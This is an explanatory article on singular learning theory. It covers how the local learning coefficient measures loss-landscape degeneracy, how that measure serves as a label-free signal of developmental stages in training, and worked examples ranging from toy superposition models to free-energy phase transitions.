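# Loss-landscape degeneracy and developmental stages as label-free signals of model structure

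## What is a label-free signal of a model's structure?

Training a neural network produces a very long list of numbers. Researchers can read all of them and still not know how the network works, because an automatic process of adjustment, not a person, produced the procedure it follows. Interpretability research tries to recover that procedure. Most of its methods start from a guess about what to look for, such as a concept, behaviour or mechanism that someone has already described. A label-free signal is a measurement that can detect a change in a network's internal structure without such a guess. The main example comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and measures how freely the network's numbers can vary before its performance suffers. Researchers repeat this measurement during training to find out when the structure changes, but working out what changed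 is a separate and usually harder problem.

### Training and the loss landscape

The numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a language model as a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) from the text before it. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the average, over positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss at a position is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave that token one chance in a hundred.

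Training starts from random parameters. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of text, works out which way to change each parameter to lower that loss, and changes all the parameters slightly. It repeats this step many thousands of times, using a new batch each time. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals so that researchers can examine the network after training as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000.

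The loss landscape is a surface whose height at each setting of the parameters is the loss at that setting. It would look like ordinary terrain for a model with two parameters, and although it can't be drawn for billions, terms such as "slope" and "flat direction" still have exact meanings. Training follows a mostly downhill path across this surface.

At the low places in this landscape, there are usually directions in which the weights can change without changing the loss. This freedom is called degeneracy. For example, a neuron adds up its inputs according to its incoming weights and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. As long as the outgoing weights are all zero, the incoming weights can take any value without changing the loss. Once training has moved the outgoing weights away from zero and the rest of the network uses the neuron, changing the incoming weights alters the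 predictions, and much of this freedom disappears. Real networks are less tidy, but the example gives a reason to expect the landscape to carry information about structure, because which directions are free depends on which parts of the network are in use.

### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Many experiments on label-free signals use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token in the text, it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds a mixture of information from the positions with the highest weights to the current token's numbers. Most transformers also have blocks of neurons in each layer that process every position separately.

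A model's parameters stay fixed while it processes a prompt, yet its predictions often improve as the prompt goes on. Given three French words with their English translations, a capable model will correctly translate a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning. The best-known mechanism for a simple form of it is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the name "Elena Vasquez" and "Elena" appears again a page later. A head in an early layer has already added a record of the previous token to each token's numbers, so "Vasquez" is marked as coming after "Elena". At the second "Elena", a head in a later layer gives a high weight to positions whose record matches the current token, so it picks out "Vasquez" and raises its probability as the next token. The later head depends on the earlier one, and the pair works even for names that never appeared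 together in the training data.

### Three ways to notice a change

Suppose a research team has the checkpoints of a training run and wants to know when the induction circuit formed. The simplest tool is a behavioural test. The team generates sequences of random tokens, repeats each sequence once, and measures at every checkpoint how much better the model predicts the second copy than the first. The test needs no access to the network's internals, but somebody has to think of it, and it covers only the ability it exercises. Two networks can also reach the same score in different ways. Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, has devoted a project to one version of this problem, which is how to tell whether a model performs well through rote memorisation or through generalisation.

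A progress measure goes further by using knowledge of the mechanism. If the team knows how the induction circuit works, it can compute at each checkpoint how much attention weight in each head goes from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. This measure may start to rise before the circuit is complete enough to improve the predictions. But someone must first reverse-engineer the mechanism, normally in the finished network, and the measure tracks only that mechanism. It would therefore miss a solution that the network used for a while and later dropped. For example, Timaeus describes transformers that first develop a general method for a regression task and later replace it with one that fits only the particular tasks in their training data.

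The remaining option uses a checkpoint, the loss and a sample of data, and needs neither a test nor a known mechanism. The team makes many small random changes to the checkpoint's parameters and records how the loss responds. The local learning coefficient (LLC) summarizes the result as one number for each checkpoint, which is lower where the landscape is more degenerate. The team then plots this number over training and looks for periods when it moves from one plateau to another. According to the post *stagewise development in neural networks*, which accompanies a 2024 paper by Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues, researchers can discover developmental stages this way "in a model- and data-agnostic way". Timaeus adds that the LLC can reveal boundaries between stages that the loss curve does not show.

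### What "label-free" covers

In "label-free", a label is a name for something in the network or its behaviour, such as "induction head", "closing bracket" or "deception", not a label on a training example. An image classifier's loss uses the class names of its training images, but measuring its LLC is still label-free because the researcher does not have to say which internal structure to expect.

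The method is "data-agnostic" in the sense that the procedure is the same for every network and dataset. The resulting number still depends on the data, because the loss is an average over data, and the same checkpoint can have one value on computer code and another on novels. Timaeus and its collaborators used this dependence to show, with variants of the LLC, that individual attention heads specialise in code or in natural language. The method also involves other human choices, including the size of the random changes and what counts as a plateau.

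The definition applies only to detecting changes. A movement in the LLC curve shows when a change happened and how large it was. To say that the network acquired an induction circuit between two checkpoints, researchers need to run behavioural tests and inspect particular heads, and both of these use labels. Timaeus relies on such work when it links stages in small transformers to bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) and to induction patterns. A team that has detected a change between steps 5,000 and 8,000 can concentrate its tests there. If none of the tests accounts for the change, the team has found something that does not yet have a name.

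The network can also change while the curve stays flat, since a single number can stay the same when one part of the network becomes more complex and another becomes less so. And the number can change for reasons that don't affect anything people care about.

Some established methods are nearly label-free. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a combination of many "features", of which only a few are active at a time. It also starts without names, but its users must assume in advance that structure takes one particular form, and someone has to name thousands of features afterwards. Those names have not always been reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams obtained different maps of the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God"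 could also respond to text with no logical connection to religion. The LLC assumes less about the form of the structure but also provides much less information about it.

The main reason to do without names is the worry that a network may use structure for which people have no concept, so no list would include it. Levine raises the possibility of an alien mind with concepts that human ones cannot express, and Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has said that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". This worry is now disputed. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can name what most neurons do. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have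 one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Other work gives it some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to squeeze extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and the result "not a significant update to the big picture", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. According to the Hindustan Times, he also doubts that names for neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent meaning could serve a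 harmful plan when it fires together with others. The size of the advance is uncertain too. Cammarata's 2023 project could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now puts the figure at about 70% in a random sample of 500 from the same model, but the newsletter thezvi rightly cautions that 1.7% and 90% are not like-for-like figures. Even if Cammarata is right, naming every neuron would make detected changes much easier to interpret but would not by itself show which combinations of neurons matter or when in training they formed.

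### Where the idea came from

Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory to deal with statistical models that classical theory leaves out, and his work began outside AI safety. Classical results assume that different parameter settings give different predictions, so that with enough data the plausible settings converge on one point. Neural networks violate this assumption, as the idle neuron above shows, and statisticians call such models singular. Watanabe's theory handles them with algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations describe. The introduction to AXRP's *31* (2024), a podcast interview with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, presents the theory as broad enough to include deep neural networks. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings and revises it as data arrive. Engineers instead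 train a network along a single path down the loss landscape, and all the later work has to consider how far the theory applies to that path.

Murfet, of the University of Melbourne, helped bring the theory to researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In July 2023, after a first summit between the two communities, Murfet and three co-authors set out a joint agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023). They were motivated by Olsson and colleagues' earlier study of induction heads and Elhage and colleagues' earlier study of superposition, in which a small network stores more features than it has neurons. They proposed that structure forms in phase transitions, rapid changes from one kind of solution to another. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) described the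 practical aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities.

The safety argument depends on the transitions being sudden. If a network changes gradually, outside observers can see where it is heading and have time to respond, but a sudden change removes that warning. The argument's weak point, which the agenda's founders acknowledged, was that nobody knew how common such transitions are in realistic networks, or whether they make a good target for alignment work. Critics added that an S-shaped drop in the loss is not enough to establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

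Four people founded Timaeus in October 2023, with a budget of $145,000, to pursue the agenda. By early 2025 it had a team of eight and about $2.5 million for the year. Its central hypothesis is that the training data's patterns and the network's design determine the loss landscape, that the landscape and the training method determine the course of learning, and that the course of learning determines which algorithm the finished network runs. A label-free signal depends on this chain. If the landscape and the algorithm are closely connected, measuring the landscape gives evidence about the algorithm, even when nobody can yet describe it. The more loosely they are connected, the less the measurement reveals beyond the landscape's geometry. Timaeus regards its 2024 experiments as confirmation of the theory's basic predictions, but concedes that they do not establish whether the techniques will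 work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters or whether they will make AI safer.

Many people now use "developmental interpretability" for any study that applies interpretability tools at successive checkpoints. Such a study might search each checkpoint for known circuits, or train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one common set of features for several checkpoints. This practice is older than Timaeus and does not need singular learning theory. Timaeus uses the term more narrowly. Its researchers treat the real training process as if it were an idealised Bayesian learner, and use singular learning theory to predict how that learner behaves and to decide what to measure. They then take those measurements on real training runs and look for changes that nobody had described before.

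Researchers also had a practical reason to begin with development. The LLC of one checkpoint is a single number, from which they can learn little about a network with millions of parameters. Plotted over a whole training run, the LLC forms a curve, and researchers can compare its shape with other things they know about the run. They can now study a finished model without its training history, using finer tools that measure one part of the network or its response to particular data.

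## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the limit on the loss is lowered. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a local version of a quantity that Watanabe had defined for a whole model. The definition uses the population loss, which is the average loss over the entire data distribution rather than a finite sample.

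Take a setting of the parameters, w*, where the population loss has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it in parameter space. Choose a tolerance ε and keep only those parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of this set, where "volume" means length for one parameter, area for two, and so on. As ε becomes very small, the volume follows the law

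V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, the multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a positive constant. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

A lower LLC means more degeneracy, because when λ is low the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, and many parameter settings remain acceptable even at a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues also treat λ as a measure of complexity. Each time the tolerance halves, the volume falls by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify where in the ball the acceptable parameters are. A degenerate solution is simple in this sense, because a rough description of its parameters is enough.

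### Four small landscapes

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². The values of w that keep the excess loss within ε lie between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 for w², but only from 0.63 to 0.2 for w⁴. The w⁴ landscape is more degenerate because its loss rises more slowly near the minimum, even though any change in w raises the loss in both cases.

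With two parameters and an excess loss of (u+v)², the loss stays the same if u rises and v falls by the same amount. Within the square where u and v each run from −1 to 1, the points with excess loss below ε form a diagonal strip with an area of about 4√ε. The exponent of ε is 1/2, the same as for the single parameter with loss w², because the direction along which the loss is constant adds nothing to the exponent.

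If a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct output is always zero, its excess loss is u²v². This is a small version of the idle neuron, because if either weight is zero, the other can take any value. The low-loss set is a cross along the two axes, with arms that narrow outwards, and its area in the same square is 2√ε · log(1/ε) + 4√ε. So λ is again 1/2, but the logarithm makes the multiplicity m equal to 2. When the tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the area of the cross falls from 1.32 to 0.22 and the area of the strip from 0.39 to 0.04, so the cross keeps a larger share of its area. Researchers still pay much more attention to λ than to m, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε.

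In general, if the excess loss is a product of even powers, such as u^(2k) · v^(2l), then λ is the smaller of 1/(2k) and 1/(2l), and m is the number of factors that attain that value. Other losses first need new coordinates that turn them into such a product, with a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume. For u² + v², the substitution v = ut gives u²(1 + t²), and a small patch of area du dv becomes u du dt. The extra factor of u raises the numerator of 1/(2k) from 1 to 2, and k is 1 here, so λ is 2/2 = 1. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist for analytic functions (those that equal a power series near each point), so λ is always a fraction of whole numbers. The coordinates can still be hard to find for a particular network.

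### Fisher information, the Hessian and what they miss

The Fisher information matrix describes how strongly small parameter changes alter a model's predictions. The log probability that the model gives each data point has a derivative with respect to every parameter, and the entries of the matrix are the covariances of these derivatives over the data. The matrix assigns zero to any direction along which the predictions do not change to first order. A model is called regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere, so that no direction has the value zero, and it is called singular otherwise.

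Near a minimum of a regular model, the loss is quadratic in every direction, so the low-loss set is an ellipsoid. It has one axis for each of the d parameters. The length of each axis is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Every regular model therefore has λ = d/2 and m = 1. For example, a regular model with a thousand parameters has an LLC of 500 at every minimum, whatever the data. In a singular model the LLC can be much lower, and some researchers interpret 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

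The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, seems a natural way to detect degeneracy. Its rank is the number of independent directions with some curvature, and its trace is the total curvature. When the model matches the true distribution exactly, the Hessian of the population loss equals the Fisher matrix, so both fail to detect the same kinds of degeneracy.

| Excess loss | Parameters | Hessian rank | Hessian trace | λ | m |
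|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 100w² | 1 | 1 | 200 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (u+v)² | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

The losses u² + v² and (u+v)² have the same parameter count and the same Hessian trace, but only (u+v)² has a free direction. The trace also rises a hundredfold from w² to 100w², although λ stays the same. The interval is narrower for 100w² but shrinks at the same rate, so only c changes. The Hessian's rank does better on these rows but fails on w⁴ and u²v², which both have rank zero and different values of λ. Lau and colleagues point out that another common measure of flatness, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, is undefined when any direction has zero curvature.

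With d parameters and rank r, λ lies between r/2 and (d+r)/4. Each curved direction contributes exactly 1/2, and each remaining direction contributes at most 1/4, because near a minimum a loss without a quadratic term can rise no faster than the fourth power of distance. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves this upper bound for polynomial networks, whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. For a million parameters and a rank of 10,000, the limits are 5,000 and 252,500, so rank alone only loosely constrains the LLC of a large and very degenerate network.

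Measures based on curvature also depend on how the network is parameterized. In many networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every output the same but changes the trace of the Hessian. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under this rescaling and under any other smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches or squeezes volumes near the minimum by a limited factor, which alters c but not the exponent.

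### Description length

Coding theory makes the interpretation of λ as complexity precise. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest complete message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who knows the model's architecture but has not seen the data. In a two-part code, the sender first specifies one of the distributions the model can express, then sends the data in a code built for that distribution, with short codewords for likely outcomes. If both parties already knew the true distribution, the sender could skip the first part. The excess length is the number of bits the message takes beyond this ideal.

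Theorem 1 of the paper shows that there is a two-part code with excess length λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. For a million data points, the leading term is about 20 bits per unit of λ, or roughly 1,000 bits for a regular model with 100 parameters (λ = 50) and 200 bits for a singular model of the same size with λ = 10.

The proof balances the lengths of the two parts of the message. A model contains infinitely many distributions, so the sender and receiver agree on a finite grid such that every distribution in the model is within ε of a grid point. Distance here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra code length per data point from using the wrong distribution. Each grid point gets a name whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space that expresses it to within ε, so distributions that many parameter settings can express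 have short names. A finer grid needs longer names, while a coarser one adds more extra code length per data point. The best compromise is to make ε proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of data points, because the total extra code length for the data then stays bounded. That leaves the length of the name, and substituting ε = a/n, for a constant a, into the volume law gives the formula in the theorem.

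The theorem assumes that the model can express the true distribution exactly, that the data points are independent, and that there are finitely many possible outcomes. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for applications to language, and suggest treating each full context window as one data point. Their λ is the learning coefficient of the whole model, which is the smallest LLC among the parameter settings that reproduce the true distribution. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to a checkpoint partway through training.

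For a particular minimum, they offer a less formal argument about storing weights at limited precision. If each cell of the storage grid can have at most the volume of the low-loss set, each weight needs about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits. At a tolerance of 0.0001, this is 6.6 bits per weight for a regular model and 1.3 bits if λ is a tenth of d. The argument ignores shape. At that tolerance, the low-loss strip for (u+v)² has the same area as four squares of side 0.1, but it is only 0.014 wide, so not even one of those squares fits inside it. In the Pythia language models, Urdshals and colleagues found that estimates of the LLC rise with the models' resistance to compression.

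In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) reach the same coefficient through the theory of computation. The Solomonoff distribution gives a string of bits the probability that a universal computer prints it when its input is random, which favours strings with short programs. Troiani and Murfet construct a program that samples a model's parameters in finer and finer detail as it prints more data. Its output probabilities match those of the Bayesian model up to a constant factor, for data of any length. The code length of the data under the Solomonoff distribution is therefore at most the total loss of the best parameters plus λ log n − (m−1) log log n and a bounded term. It may be shorter than this, since an unrelated program may describe the same data more briefly.

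### What the value is relative to

λ does not measure how complicated a function is in itself. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has one parameter, w, between 0 and 1, and outputs w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x). Here f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a huge table of random values. The model expresses the identity at w = 1, with λ = 1/2. It expresses the table at w = 0, where λ is only 1/16 because the excess loss grows as w¹⁶. The random table counts as the simpler solution because it is built into the model.

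They devised the example partly in response to Skalse's 2023 criticism of singular learning theory. They accept his point that a preference for low λ would not by itself explain why neural networks tend to find simple functions. They conjecture that the weights of a real network are more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, in which case λ might track a more general kind of simplicity.

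The LLC, λ, depends on the data as well as the weights. Suppose a model predicts u·x₁ + v·x₂ when the correct answer is always zero, and consider the solution u = v = 0. If the two inputs vary independently and on the same scale, the excess loss is u² + v² and λ is 1. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, only the sum of the weights affects the output, so the excess loss is (u+v)² and λ is 1/2. Researchers can therefore attribute a change in the LLC between two checkpoints to the weights only if they use the same data distribution for both.

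The exact coefficient can differ from anything we can measure. Suppose the inputs in this example are almost equal, typically differing by 0.01. Then λ is exactly 1 again, since the data distinguish the weights, but the low-loss set still looks like the diagonal strip until the tolerance ε falls to around 0.0001. λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, while every practical estimate uses a finite tolerance and may reflect degeneracy that is only approximate. For a study of network structure, this is not necessarily a defect, because a distinction that hardly affects the loss may hardly matter to the network's behaviour.

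### Where exact values are known

Exact values of the coefficient are rare because mathematicians have had to find suitable coordinates for one type of model at a time. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists earlier solutions for mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, factor analysis and a few kinds of neural network.

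Among neural networks, the most useful case is the deep linear network, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. With one hidden layer this is the statistical method of reduced-rank regression, which Aoyagi and Watanabe solved, and in 2024 Aoyagi published a formula for any depth. The formula needs only the widths of the layers and the rank of the true relationship between inputs and outputs. A network with ten inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs has 40 weights, so a regular model of its size would have λ = 20. Aoyagi's formula gives 18 if the true relationship has rank 2, 14 if it has rank 1, and 9.5 if the outputs do not depend on the inputs at all. In the rank 2 case, any invertible 2×2 matrix can transform the hidden units if the next layer undoes it. The weights can therefore move in four directions without changing the network's output, and half of the remaining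 36 is 18. The values for lower ranks are smaller because the network has hidden units it does not need, which gives the weights extra freedom. Depth can increase degeneracy too. When Lau and colleagues applied the formula to random linear networks with between 2 and 800 hidden layers, λ fell as depth increased, even though the number of weights rose.

Three papers from 2026 extend the range of known values and bounds. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give what they describe as the first deterministic algorithm that finds the exact local value for any polynomial loss in two parameters. It plots the exponents of the polynomial's terms as points in a plane and forms a region, the Newton polygon, from those points and everything above and to the right of them. In suitable coordinates, λ is 1/δ, where δ is the height at which the diagonal enters this region. For u²v² the diagonal enters at height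 2, which gives the correct value of 1/2. For (u+v)² it enters at height 1, which gives the wrong value, but changing coordinates to make the loss the square of a single variable corrects this. The algorithm finds such changes in a limited number of steps. Applying it to polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in each layer showed that λ can fall as layers are added there too.

Graziani obtains exact values for polynomial networks with many parameters. If the derivative has full rank, apart from the network's symmetries, at every parameter setting that produces the true function, then λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the number of symmetry directions. This holds even for some functions where the set of functions the network can express crosses itself. The learning coefficient is the minimum of values that each belong to a single parameter setting, so it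 does not depend on how distant settings are related.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions such as swish. The bound is half the rank of the Fisher matrix plus a term for the redundant hidden units. For a network with one input and one output, this term depends on the orders of the activation function's non-zero derivatives at zero, which for swish are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The orders are added from lowest to highest until the sum reaches the number of redundant units, and the term is half the number of orders used, with the last counted as a fraction if only part of it fits. Ten redundant swish units use 1, 2, 4 and half of 6, which makes 3.5 orders and a term of 1.75. The 20 weights of these units therefore add at most 1.75 to λ, whereas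 20 weights in a regular model would add 10. With one input, the bound agrees with earlier exact results, but with two or more inputs it is sometimes too high.

None of this work reaches a transformer of practical size, whose true LLC remains unknown, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling.

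## Why should degeneracy change in stages as a model learns?

The reason to expect stages comes from a formula that Watanabe proved for Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which spreads a fixed amount of weight over all possible parameter settings. When data arrive, the learner multiplies each setting's weight by the probability that the setting gave to the data. It then rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives the posterior. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of its total weight before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the largest share of the posterior.

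### Deriving the free energy formula

Let L(w) be the loss at w (the average negative log probability of the data) and let φ(w) be the prior. After n data points, the setting w has weight φ(w) · e^(−nL(w)), and the free energy of a region is

F = −log ∫ φ(w) · e^(−nL(w)) dw

where the integral runs over the region. Suppose the lowest loss in the region is at w*. The loss anywhere else is L(w*) plus some excess. The first part puts the same factor, e^(−nL(w*)), into every weight in the region, and this factor contributes n · L(w*) to the free energy.

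What remains is the integral of e^(−n · excess), weighted by the prior. This exponential is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where the excess is many times 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly proportional to the volume of the settings whose excess loss is below 1/n. The volume law that defines the LLC, with ε = 1/n, gives this volume as c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm produces the free energy formula:

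F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

The constant depends on c and on how much prior weight lies near w*. For one parameter with excess loss w², the exact integral is √(π/n), and its negative logarithm is ½ log n − 0.57, which agrees with λ = 1/2. The terms in λ and m are the same as in the coded message because the free energy is the length of a code for the data.

This sketch ignores how the loss measured on a finite sample fluctuates around the population loss. Under the technical conditions of Watanabe's theorem, these fluctuations add only a bounded random term. The derivation also assumes the loss is a negative log likelihood, so training by reward requires a separate extension of the theory.

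### Why the preferred region can switch

Suppose region A is simpler and region B is more accurate, so that A has the lower λ and B the lower loss. Without the smaller terms, the difference between their free energies is

F(A) − F(B) = n · (loss of A − loss of B) − (λ of B − λ of A) · log n

The accuracy term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. The simpler region A therefore has the lower free energy when there are few data, and the more accurate region B does when there are enough. Their free energies are equal when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this internal model selection, because the trade-off between fit and complexity that statisticians use to choose among separate models applies here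 to regions of a single model. A Bayesian phase transition is the point at which the region with the lower free energy changes from one to the other. In a regular model, λ is d/2 at every minimum, so the complexity term cannot favour one minimum over another.

### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues tested the argument on a network small enough for exact calculation, adapted from one that Elhage and colleagues designed to study superposition. It compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. In each example, one randomly chosen input has a random value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero.

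The weights give each input an arrow in a plane. An input of size 0.5 puts the hidden layer at the point halfway along its arrow. To reconstruct each input, the network takes the dot product of this point with that input's arrow (which is largest when the directions agree), adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. The network has 18 parameters, made up of two coordinates for each of the six arrows and six biases.

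The important solutions are regular polygons, with the tips of the arrows as corners. The 4-gon has four arrows at right angles. It reconstructs four inputs perfectly and ignores the other two. The 5-gon handles five inputs at the price of some interference, since an input of 1 produces about 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbouring one. In the 6-gon, all six inputs have an arrow, but the arrows are closer together and the corresponding numbers are 1.13 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues derived exact coefficients for three solutions:

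| Solution | Treatment of the sixth input | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | ignored, output always 0 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | ignored, output always 1/12, the input's average | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | has its own arrow | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Counting the directions that change the loss and halving the total gives the same values of λ. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 6-gon's 18 directions count, and half of 17 is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss. This removes three more directions, leaving 14, and half of 14 is 7. The 5⁺-gon lacks this freedom because its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and its sixth arrow must have length zero.

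### Where the 5-gon gives way to the 6-gon

If we drop the smaller terms and treat the losses in the table as negative log likelihoods per data point, the 5-gon and the 6-gon tie near n = 445, where 0.02055 · n = 1.5 · log n. At n = 100, the 5-gon has about 128 times the weight of the 6-gon. At n = 1,000, the 6-gon has about 27,000 times the weight of the 5-gon.

The switch is fairly gradual at this scale. The odds go from 20 to 1 in favor of the 5-gon at about n = 260 to 20 to 1 in favor of the 6-gon at about n = 615. If the differences in loss and in λ were both a hundred times larger, the odds would still be even at n = 445, but the same swing would take only three or four data points. The sharpness of a Bayesian transition therefore depends on how much λ changes.

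The tie depends on the assumption about the losses. Chen and colleagues define the model's probability for an example as proportional to e^(−½ · squared error), so the loss per data point should be half the squared error, but their table lists the full squared error. The five-input version of the network confirms this. Its 4-gon leaves out one input, which is active one time in five and has a mean square of 1/3 when active, so the full squared error is 1/15, or 0.0667, the same as the listed loss. Halving the losses moves the tie from 445 to about 1,010.

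The constants also affect where the switch is predicted. The prior was a normal distribution centred on zero, which gives less weight to large parameters, and the 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases than the 5-gon. This raises the 6-gon's free energy by about 2.75 relative to the 5-gon's. Chen and colleagues included this difference and predicted a switch at n = 601. With halved losses, the same calculation gives about 1,317.

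To find the switch by experiment, they generated ten datasets at each sample size, drew parameter settings from the posterior with a Monte Carlo sampler, and sorted these by their number of corners and positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. This agrees well with 601 if the sampler used the squared error without the half. If it used the probability model the paper describes, the switch came at about half the predicted sample size. Even the good agreement depends on leaving out other constants, such as c in the volume law, and each unit of difference in those constants would move the predicted switch by about 55 data points.

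The evidence is stronger for the direction of the switch than for the sample size at which it happens. With five inputs, Chen and colleagues found the corresponding change from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss, and most of the posterior stayed around it at every sample size, as the theory predicts. But their test covers only a narrow range of sample sizes, because below n = 400 many sampled settings were too far from any known polygon to classify reliably, and at n = 4,000 most of the sampler's chains rarely left the region where they started.

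### What gradient descent did

Chen and colleagues then trained the six-input network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. They started runs near a 4-gon, so that each would begin at a high loss, and used the same 1,000 data points throughout. The loss stayed on a plateau, dropped suddenly, and settled on another plateau. At every plateau the arrows formed one of the polygons from their catalogue, and at every drop the estimated LLC rose sharply. They called the loss and LLC curves "opposing staircases". Another 400 runs, started from settings sampled from the posterior at n = 100, also had plateaus at the catalogued losses.

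In an appendix, Chen and colleagues show such a transition in only seven of the runs from 30 random seeds. The LLC estimates ranked the solutions in the right order, but they were negative at some very degenerate 4-gons, which is impossible for the true value.

These results led them to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior. The free energies of the same two regions should change order at some sample size n. They observed eight kinds of transition and concluded that six probably have such an antecedent. The other two would occur at small n, where the constants matter too much to tell. The hypothesis is less demanding than it may seem, because training already lowers the loss. If the constants are equal, the free energies change order whenever the region with the lower loss also has the higher λ. Testing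 the hypothesis is therefore close to checking whether the LLC rises each time the loss drops.

### From more data to more training steps

Watanabe's theorem describes how a posterior changes as the number of data points, n, grows. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, n was fixed at 1,000 and only the number of steps increased. A Bayesian learner with the same data would put most of its weight on the 6-gon. Gradient descent instead passed through various 4-gons to the 5-gon, and Chen and colleagues never observed a step from there to the 6-gon. They suggest that such a step may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment. Unlike a posterior, a training run needs a path to move between distant regions, and higher loss along the way may block it.

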